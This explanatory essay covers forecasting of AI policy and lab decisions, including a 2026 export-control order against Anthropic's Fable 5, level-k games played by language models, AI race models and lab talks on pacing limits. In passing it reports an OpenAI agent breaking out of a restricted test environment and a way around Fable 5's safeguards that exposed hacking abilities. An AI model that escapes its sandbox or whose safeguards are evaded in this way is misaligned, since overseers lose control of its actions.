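Some forecasts of government policy come from small groups of invited experts, who can discuss questions too complicated for a forecasting website. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and specialists. The participants took four scenarios for 2030, listed what might lead to each, and forecast how American policies would change the chances.

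On hardware policy, workshop participants forecast whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An organisation counted if its largest training run used at least a tenth of the computing power behind the first "transformative" AI. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, and the lower figure presumably assumes that the policies are in place. Only five or six people answered each question on average, so much of the 17-point gap could have disappeared if one or two of them had changed their minds. Metaculus cautioned against treating the numbers as authoritative.

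One group also wrote a story about how the world might come to pause AI development. In the story, OpenAI is developing GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was very close to what happened. Export controls on China also keep getting stronger and better coordinated. That was a natural reading of American policy in 2023, but it turned out to be wrong within two years. The story was an illustration rather than a forecast, so it shouldn't be scored as one, but it shows that policy can be harder to extrapolate than technology.

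At a later workshop, described in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts researched and discussed whether the US government would run the project that builds advanced AI, then gave estimates. The organisers supplied base rates from past inventions such as the computer and the atomic bomb, some led by governments and some by private companies.

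The average estimate was 34%, assuming that an American project is the first to reach a milestone the organisers call AIR-10 and does so by 2035. Participants thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%). They gave 4% each to a government laboratory and a nationalised company, and 3% to the government legally compelling a private company.

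The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The experts may have known something the forecasters didn't, or people who study government involvement may overestimate it. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the 34% forecast is mostly a reason for planners to prepare for both outcomes. Nobody can score the forecast until the milestone is reached, or at all if it is reached abroad or after 2035.

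In October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters two questions about whether China could build its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. It planned to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's expert analysts. American controls restrict China's access to these machines, so the answer affects how long the controls will matter.

| Type of machine | Minimum output | Deadline |
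|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, the older technology | 140 wafers an hour | 1 January 2026 |
| EUV, for the most advanced chips | 90 wafers an hour | 1 January 2030 |

The experts used the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise. They were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of RAND's report. Only the first deadline had passed when RAND published the report in May 2026, so the comparison must depend largely on one question and is weak evidence that experts forecast better than the crowd.

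That question almost certainly resolved No. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines for the first time. Tom's Hardware wrote that the first units were for testing in chip factories and that nobody had disclosed how many wafers they could process.

In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd's last forecast was 45%. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* starts from historical baselines and argues that predicting any date in the 2020s for Chinese EUV machines needs strong justification. If that's right, the crowd greatly overestimated China's chances, and officials who relied on its forecast would have underestimated how long the controls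 would remain effective.

### The order against Fable 5

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and superforecasters, when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

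Panel members who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model as too dangerous for general release, and that the EU would gain new powers over AI models in August. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint by labs would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can publish it.

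On 9 June, the day before the survey closed, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for the general public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that used export-control powers to bar it from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, explains that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

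Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which could give users access to Mythos's powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case, and that it could get similar help from rival models the government had not acted against.

Two groups of forecasters had been asked about almost exactly this kind of intervention, but the order did not meet the criteria of either question. It did not count as a Yes on the LEAP question because Fable 5 had already been public for three days. If the same letter had arrived on 8 June, it might well have counted. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about controls on frontier AI was open until 31 July, but its criteria excluded measures against a single company.

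The criteria were reasonable, since LEAP's question was about governments blocking new releases and RAND's was about general policy. But a reader who took the 25% by 2028 as the chance of the government disrupting a model for safety reasons would have badly misjudged the risk. Spread evenly over about two years, 25% is only around 0.25% a week.

There were signs of trouble before the order. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, so people inside the company and the administration may have had some warning of the order.

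But the earlier measures concerned what the government and its contractors could buy. An export ban on a model already available to hundreds of millions of people had no precedent, and Kahn found that industry insiders and policy experts reacted with disbelief. The ban also conflicted with the administration's wider policy. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not see why a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China would stop the British from using American models. Afterwards, others thought Anthropic should have expected the ban because it had described its own product as dangerous. None of the people Kahn quotes had put a probability on it beforehand.

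### Betting on when it would end

Polymarket then opened contracts on when American customers would get Fable 5 back. A version that excluded foreigners would count, but private access for selected organisations would not. The contracts could therefore resolve Yes if either the government withdrew the order or Anthropic found a way to check its users' nationality.

The surviving prices come from two Orrery snapshots, *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* and *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*.

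| Date of price | Fable 5 back by | Price | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 26 June | 25% | No |
| 24 June | 1 July | 65% | Yes |
| 24 June | 31 July | 91% | Yes |
| 24 June | 31 December | 96% | Yes |
| 30 June, late morning in Washington | 3 July | 24% | Yes |
| 1 July | 3 July | 99% | Yes |

The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Fable 5 was back online by the next day.

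On 24 June traders had little doubt that the model would return, and they were fairly good at guessing when. The 1 July contract had apparently risen 37 points that day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that same week. This was public evidence of progress, but the dates are too imprecise to show that it caused the rise.

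Traders' confidence then fell just before the order ended. The prices on 24 June implied that if Fable was still offline after 26 June, it had a 53% chance of returning by 1 July ((65 − 25) / (100 − 25)). By the morning of 30 June, traders gave only a 24% chance of a return by 3 July. They may have taken several days of silence as a sign that the talks were going badly. Fable returned within about a day, which gave the 24% forecast a Brier score of 0.58.

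The 24% may not deserve much weight, however. The price history for that contract starts on 30 June, and all $50,500 of its trading took place within the following 24 hours, so the first price may reflect only a few early orders. Thin trading also explains why, on 24 June, the contract for 30 June stood at 41% while the one for 1 July stood at 65%, a large gap for dates one day apart. Traders had put only $40 into the 30 June contract.

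By the morning of 30 June, the evidence available to outsiders suggested that the order would end fairly soon, but it didn't indicate which day. Anthropic had said from the start that it was trying to restore access. It also had a strong reason to settle, because it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and a ban on its best product would worry investors. The government had already allowed part of what the company wanted.

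The negotiators had the facts that forecasters were missing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said afterwards that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic. The company agreed to give federal authorities early access to future models and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The negotiators knew which of these terms were still in dispute, and would have had an obvious advantage if they had traded.

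### Laws, rules and letters

Government actions are easier to forecast when many people have to agree to them in public. A federal law needs votes in both houses of Congress. In June 2025 and again in December, the RAND crowd put the chance that a law substantively regulating AI would pass that year at 1% (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*). Over the same months, the forecast for new export controls, which the Commerce Department can issue without a vote, fell from about 50% to 10%.

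Forecasters can also see scheduled powers coming, at least in part. LEAP's members knew that the EU's new powers would begin in August 2026, but they couldn't know whether European officials would use them.

Rules that companies and officials argue over in public are harder to predict. The listing of SMIC, the ban on the A800 and the rule on remote access to chips all followed weeks or months of reports that something was coming, so the main uncertainty was the date. Public lobbying can mislead forecasters, though. Huang's comments about Blackwell chips reflected what Nvidia wanted but were a poor guide to what the US government would allow by March.

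Outsiders have almost nothing to follow before a government department acts by letter, because a letter needs no draft, comment period or vote, and the recipient may be the first to know. The 2020 notice about SMIC and the order against Fable 5 were both of this kind. Such actions can also end abruptly. The Fable order lasted 18 days, whereas the AI export rule that the administration dropped in May 2025 was still awaiting formal repeal five months later. American Action Forum sees the Fable order as a sign that export controls are expanding from chips to AI models, which would give departments more occasions to write such letters.

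Forecasters can still make useful predictions about letters by asking a broader question. The Fable 5 order was the third federal measure against Anthropic since February 2026, and later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In May, a forecaster could reasonably have said that Washington would probably surprise a leading lab again by the end of the summer. That forecast would have been enough for a business to arrange a backup model, even though it didn't identify Fable 5 as the model that would go offline.

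## What happens when labs and governments act on forecasts of one another?

A lab choosing a launch date has to guess when its rivals will launch, while the rivals make the same guess about the lab. A government considering chip controls has to guess whether its allies will follow. An outsider trying to predict these choices needs to know both what each lab or government wants and what it expects the others to do.

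The economist John Maynard Keynes described this kind of problem in his *General Theory* (1936). He imagined a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. To win, a reader should ignore their own taste and pick the faces they expect others to pick. But the others are doing the same, so the reader has to predict what people will expect other people to expect. Keynes thought professional investors behaved like this, and economists now call such games beauty contests.

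Prediction markets are partly beauty contests too. Someone who thinks a model has a 50% chance of launching this month may still pay 60 cents for the contract if they expect to sell it for 70 next week. The final payout limits this, because whoever holds the contract at the end gets $1 or nothing.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Economists turned Keynes's idea into a game with numbers. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so they pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that far picks 22, and another step leads to 15. After k steps the guess is

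50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

Researchers call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, and a level-k player picks the best number assuming the others reason one step less. The guesses shrink towards 0 as the level rises. 0 is the game's equilibrium because if everyone picks it, nobody can do better by changing their own number.

Real players stop reasoning well before they reach 0. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the average guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment was 36.7. The target, two thirds of that average, was about 24.5, so a player who reasoned to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at 22. A forecaster who assumes that lab executives are perfectly logical may therefore do worse than one who assumes they think a step or two ahead.

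Averages also hide large differences between people. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses results from an earlier two-player experiment. With two players, the lower number always wins because it is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. About 36% of the professionals, who knew game theory, picked 0, compared with 10% of the students. The professionals still averaged 27.7, so those who did not pick 0 averaged about 43. The overall average suggests people who reason one and a half steps ahead, which describes few of the professionals.

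### How language models play

Forecasters can use language models to simulate decision-makers, and decision-makers can ask the models for advice, so it matters how the models play such games. Trencsenyi and colleagues had four models play the two-player game and reworded its description to make the game harder to recognise. The last column converts each average guess into a number of reasoning steps.

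| Player | Average guess | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.3 |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o reasoned further than the experts by this measure, but no model ever picked 0. The researchers suspect that the models had mostly learned from texts about versions of the game with more players, where 0 is not an obvious answer.

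Telling a model whom to imitate made little difference. GPT-4o guessed 14 on average when it played a first-year student and 10.5 when it played a professor of game theory. The real students guessed 35.6. Similarly, a model asked to play a lab's chief executive could reason to its own usual depth rather than the executive's.

Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, to test whether models change their reasoning as a game goes on. In the number game, the larger models generally guessed lower, but the largest guessed 44.4 almost every time. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest allowed number instead of 50.

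The number game lasted only one round, so Teo used a second game to see whether play changed over time. Four players each get 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token a player puts in a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group gains from each contribution, but the contributor gets back less than they put in. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. Models of every size raised their contributions slightly on average. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but with one exception it did not give less in the final round, even when the instructions made clear that the round was the last.

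Teo concludes that a model adapts its level of reasoning to the type of game but does not change it during a game. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate labs that compete for years and learn from each other's moves. However, the evidence comes from one family of fairly small models, and Teo cites other research in which more advanced models did stop cooperating in the last round.

Ten copies of one model playing ten labs would also tend to reason to the same depth. Making their answers more random only scatters them around the same point. Mixing different models and settings worked better in Teo's tests. It raised the spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200.

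People play differently when they face a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment in which 72 students played the number game in groups of three, first against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and more of them picked 0 against the models. Those who did said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

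They were wrong about the models, which both picked 50. The mistake didn't make them lose, because any number below 50 would have beaten two opponents at 50. The experiment took place in April 2024, and the models were already old by then. Still, if executives also expect a rival that plans with AI to think further ahead, they may act earlier or more aggressively than against a rival they consider ordinary.

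### Two labs and a launch date

Suppose two labs each plan to launch a model on day 30, and each would like to launch a week before the other. A lab that expects its rival to stick to day 30 moves to day 23. If it expects the rival to move to day 23 as well, it moves to day 16, and one more step of this reasoning takes it to day 9. Unlike in the number game, where each step is smaller than the last, every step here is a full week, so the launch dates keep moving earlier at the same pace until the labs run out of time to test their models.

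If neither lab can finish testing its model before day 14, both launch on day 14. Neither gets the week's lead it wanted, and both lose 16 days they could have spent on further tests.

A forecaster who understands this game still needs to know how many steps ahead the labs think and how soon they could be ready. Labs that think one or two steps ahead, as most people do in experiments, would launch between day 16 and day 23. Labs that think further ahead would launch as soon as they could, and that date depends on test results that outsiders can't see. A lab under pressure may also shorten its tests and be ready sooner.

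The example assumes that each lab gains most by releasing just before its rival, which won't always be true. A lab with the weaker model might prefer to release in a quiet week, when nobody will compare the two. Labs also hide their release dates, partly to stop rivals from timing releases against them.

### Have labs moved launches for a rival?

There is some evidence that labs and governments have acted on forecasts of one another, and most of it concerns OpenAI. In February 2023 the *New York Times*, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the company, reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to release a chatbot quickly in late 2022 because they worried that rivals would release theirs first. The result was ChatGPT. If the report is right, OpenAI was acting on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

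In January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", without saying which ones. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said ten days before his comment that it was a couple of weeks away, so its release date probably did not change.

In December 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2 in response to Google's Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the company's emergency push to compete had helped, but was not why the model came out that week. Outsiders cannot check which account is right.

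Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because releases often fall close together by chance. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and this may well have been deliberate, as many people assumed. But labs now release about 15 models a month, so a lab choosing a day at random would share it with another release about 39% of the time, and would land within a day of one even more often.

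Governments may also change the timing of their rules because of what they expect others to do. In 2023 the American government required Nvidia to get a licence for its A800 chip more than three weeks before the published rule took effect. Buyers had an obvious reason to rush their orders before that date, and officials may have wanted to prevent this, but that is a guess.

### When everyone reads the same forecast

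In the launch example each lab wants to act differently from its rival, but in other decisions labs want to act alike. A lab loses customers if it tests its model for much longer than its competitors do, and risks its reputation if it tests for much less time. Each lab therefore has to weigh how much testing its model needs against how much testing it expects other labs to do.

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed choices of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each player wants to be close to a target,

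(1 − r) × the right answer + r × the average choice of the others,

where r is how much matching the others counts. Nobody knows the right answer. Each player has a private signal, such as a lab's own test results, and everyone sees the same public signal, such as a published forecast.

If the two signals are equally precise and r is zero, a player should give each a weight of 0.5. If matching matters, the public signal becomes more useful because it also helps predict what the others will do. Call its weight w. The best estimate of the right answer is halfway between the two signals. The others will put weight w on the public signal and the rest on their private ones, and the best guess about those private signals is again the halfway point. Putting this together gives

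w = ½ + ½rw, so w = 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.8, the weight is 1/1.2, or 0.83.

Suppose a lab's own results suggest ten weeks of testing and a public forecast suggests four. A lab that cared only about the right answer would test for seven weeks. If matching other labs makes up 80% of its goal, it tests for five. It moves closer to the forecast because it expects the other labs to follow the forecast, not because it has become more confident in it.

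Suppose the public forecast comes from an AI forecasting system that every lab consults. If the system recommends three weeks too little testing, each lab cuts its testing by 2.5 weeks, compared with 1.5 weeks if matching did not matter. The labs' private errors partly cancel out across the industry, but this error does not, because they all share it. An outsider who saw five labs choose similar testing periods might be reassured by what looked like five separate judgments, even though the similarity came mostly from one system.

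The extra weight depends on each lab knowing that the others rely on the same system. If they all used it in secret, each would have no reason to go above 0.5, although they would still share its errors. People also seem to react less strongly than the model predicts. If a player assumes that the others care only about the right answer, and so give the public signal a weight of 0.5, the best response is 0.7. The best response to 0.7 is 0.78. In experiments by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann (2014), players' weights were below the equilibrium and closer to what about two steps of this reasoning would produce.

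Labs may still be better off with public forecasts. The economist Lars Svensson pointed out that, in Morris and Shin's model, making a public signal more accurate does harm only if that signal is much less precise than the private ones. With r = 0.8, private signals would have to be more than eight times as precise as the public one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. A lab's private information is unlikely to be that much more precise about what Congress will do, but it could easily be so about the lab's own unreleased model, which the lab has tested and the forecasting system has had no access to.

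### Does it help to know how far along a rival is?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that labs race more recklessly when they know how close their rivals are. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

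Suppose two teams both know who is ahead, and each cares only about winning safely, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader's ability is 0.2 above its rival's, it can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, because the rival could then overtake it by cutting safety further. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead were 0.7, the chance would be 30%.

Without any information, even about their own ability, the teams can't adjust their safety level to the gap between their abilities. If abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, working through the model for two teams gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With full information, the average lead is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Knowing the gap makes the race safer when the gap is larger than 0.5, but the gap is smaller than that three times out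 of four.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reach a less pessimistic result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They also find that information helps when rivals turn out to be far apart and does harm when they turn out to be close. But in their model, a small advantage can improve a team's chances without guaranteeing victory, and information about rivals can then lower the overall risk.

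As an example with invented numbers, suppose two equal teams both have a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting its level to 0.6. If the faster team always wins, the cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, and its chance of winning safely from 40% to 60%. If the cut raises its chance of winning only to 55%, its chance of winning safely falls to 33%. When cutting safety adds so little to the chance of winning, learning that a rival is close gives a team much less reason to take risks.

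The better model for AI labs depends on how much the first lab to reach a milestone would gain. So far the leading labs have taken turns at the top and sold similar products, which suggests that no single launch decides the race. That could change if a lab's AI became able to improve itself quickly, since a lead of a few weeks might then grow into a permanent one. A lab that believes this will act as if a short lead could decide the race, even if it is wrong, so a forecaster needs to know what executives believe.

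### OpenAI's proposal for joint limits

In late 2026 the two leading American labs began to negotiate in public about slowing down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for labs to improve their models more slowly and warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial pressure could set off a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but also pointed out that Anthropic was ahead at the time. A competitor could reasonably wonder whether a slowdown would improve safety or just protect Anthropic's lead.

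OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in November. Labs would adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next word a 25% chance every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. "Pretraining loss" is the logarithm of perplexity.

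Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures too.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argued that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules.

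Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included its own loss curve "in kind" and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A lab could also change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

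A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures behind the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan wants labs to also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs held back by a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train models.

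### What each lab has to believe

Whether either lab would accept a limit depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the results are worth these amounts to a lab.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Lab races | 7 | 4 |

If the lab thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Two labs with these preferences both hold back if each expects the other to, and both race if each expects the other to race.

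If racing ahead of a cautious rival were worth 12 instead of 7, the lab would race whatever it expected the rival to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasts of the rival wouldn't keep the lab from racing, and only penalties or some other change in the rewards would.

The labs' public statements are only weak evidence that they see the first kind of game. In both versions, a lab that intends to race is better off if its rival holds back, so it has good reason to sound cooperative. Actions that put a lab at a disadvantage are more convincing. Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, after one of its agents had broken out of a restricted test environment, and that OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also gave rivals useful information by publishing its perplexity figures. Anthropic then matched the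 disclosure, but a lab gives up much less by publishing a chart than by delaying a model.

Kaplan's point about gaming applies to these expectations too. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is holding back, and the rival then reports a score within the limit. A rival that was holding back would always report such a score. If a rival that was secretly racing could fake such a score 80% of the time, the probability that the rival is holding back rises only to 56%, just short of the 57% needed. If it could fake one only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 91%. A measure that is hard to fake could therefore make an agreement possible even if neither lab's intentions changed.

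Inspectors could have a similar effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation in November. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit and outside evaluators who work inside labs with employee-like access. Such evaluators could see reinforcement learning that isn't reflected in a loss figure.

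The race models are a reason to be careful about disclosure. If the figures showed that OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level, each might feel more pressure to cut corners. The figures probably don't show that yet, because labs use different data and split up text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, but they do show how fast each lab is improving. More comparable scores would make a joint limit easier to enforce, but would also give each lab a better estimate of how close its rival is.

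A forecaster asked about these talks should give a binding limit a much lower probability than an agreement on what to measure. The labs have already exchanged data, and agreeing on what to measure would require little of them. A binding limit would need an agreed number, a trusted way to check compliance, and probably the participation of Google, Meta and others. Anthropic's existing safety policy already makes some delays depend on what competitors do, which is another reason for the lower probability.

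### Forecasts scored against other forecasts

Some forecasting questions are beauty contests, in which forecasters predict one another's judgments. Researchers use them when the real answer would come too late or might never be clear enough to score. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes using this method, called reciprocal scoring, with top forecasters. Someone estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction this century can't expect to be paid in 2100 for being right, so researchers can instead pay them next week for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

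The hope is that everyone will settle on their honest estimate, because that is the most natural thing for strangers to agree on. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and others (2021), forecasters rewarded in this way were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes.

If only matching others counts, r in Morris and Shin's formula is 1 and the weight on the public signal is 1/(2 − 1), or 1. A forecaster then has no reason to use private evidence. Someone who had learned that a lab was about to abandon a safety promise would be rewarded for hiding this, unless they thought the other forecasters knew too. The method is therefore better suited to questions where skilled people can reason from the same public facts than to questions that depend on inside information.

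A survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel led to a dispute over a related kind of question. In 2025, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

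Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it does not, they expect 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then

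0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 10% = 25%.

The best answer is 25% if the researchers score it by squared error, as they planned to, and 10% if they score it by absolute error. Most readers would want to know a different number, 20%. Another member might also answer 25%, but for a different reason, such as expecting the panel to split the same way whatever happens.

The institute corrected the wording of its report. Its researchers defended the question itself because votes can be counted, while people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. They also trusted the panel's judgment more than any one member's, and said the report's main findings did not depend on this question. But at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, so some of the answers behind the 23% may have been ordinary probabilities, and correcting the report's wording cannot separate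 those from the rest.

A survey could avoid this by asking two questions, one about how likely rapid progress is and one about how the panel will vote. The same approach would suit questions about safety promises, where people often disagree about whether a lab has broken one. A panel vote would give researchers a result to score forecasts against, but a forecaster who thought a popular lab had broken its promise could still score well by predicting that the panel would trust the lab because of its reputation.

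## What happens when a forecast is published and its subjects read it?

Suppose a forecasting website gives a lab an 80% chance of releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. Journalists ask the lab about the figure, uneasy employees quote it in meetings, and the lab decides to wait, though the forecast may have been accurate before people read it.

Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast on the event it forecasts. Machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction. A self-defeating forecast makes its event less likely, and a self-fulfilling one makes it more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give a hospital example of each in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. Hospitals use software to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give those patients extra care, so fewer of them return. Other software predicts which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw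 life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor forecast. If the patient then dies, nobody can tell whether they would have died even with treatment.

Publishing a forecast about an AI lab could make the predicted outcome more or less likely. If the forecast gives a high probability that a lab will abandon a safety promise, the lab's employees and customers might insist that it keep the promise. Rival labs might also conclude that nobody keeps such promises and drop their own, which would give the first lab a reason to do the same.

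### Can a public forecast be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 dissertation that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible, because when people widely accept a forecast, their reactions make it wrong. If every farmer reads that wheat will be expensive next year, for example, they all plant more and the price falls. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. Holmes can ride to Dover or get off earlier, but he should switch if he thinks Moriarty has predicted his choice.

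Two papers answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a commodity whose suppliers read a forecast of its price. Both papers conclude that a correct public forecast can exist even though people react to it.

Suppose a forecast gives an event a single probability, f, and let g(f) be the event's true probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is right if g(f) = f, and mathematicians call such an f a fixed point of g. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, g(f) can't be below f when f = 0 or above f when f = 1. If g is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump, then g(f) must equal f for at least one f from 0 to 1.

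Suppose the lab reacts to forecasts of an early release according to

g(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f.

If the website publishes 80%, the true probability falls to 32%. If it publishes 32% instead, the lab relaxes and the true probability is 61%. A published forecast f is correct when f = 0.8 − 0.6f, which gives f = 0.5. If the website publishes 50%, the lab reacts just enough to make the true probability 50%.

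To find that number, the forecaster has to know how readers will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, if the website underestimates the lab's sensitivity by half, it will use 0.8 − 0.3f and publish 62%, but the true probability will then be 43%.

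In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question of whether a correct public forecast exists to economies with uncertainty. A statistically correct one could fail to exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

### Thresholds and coin flips

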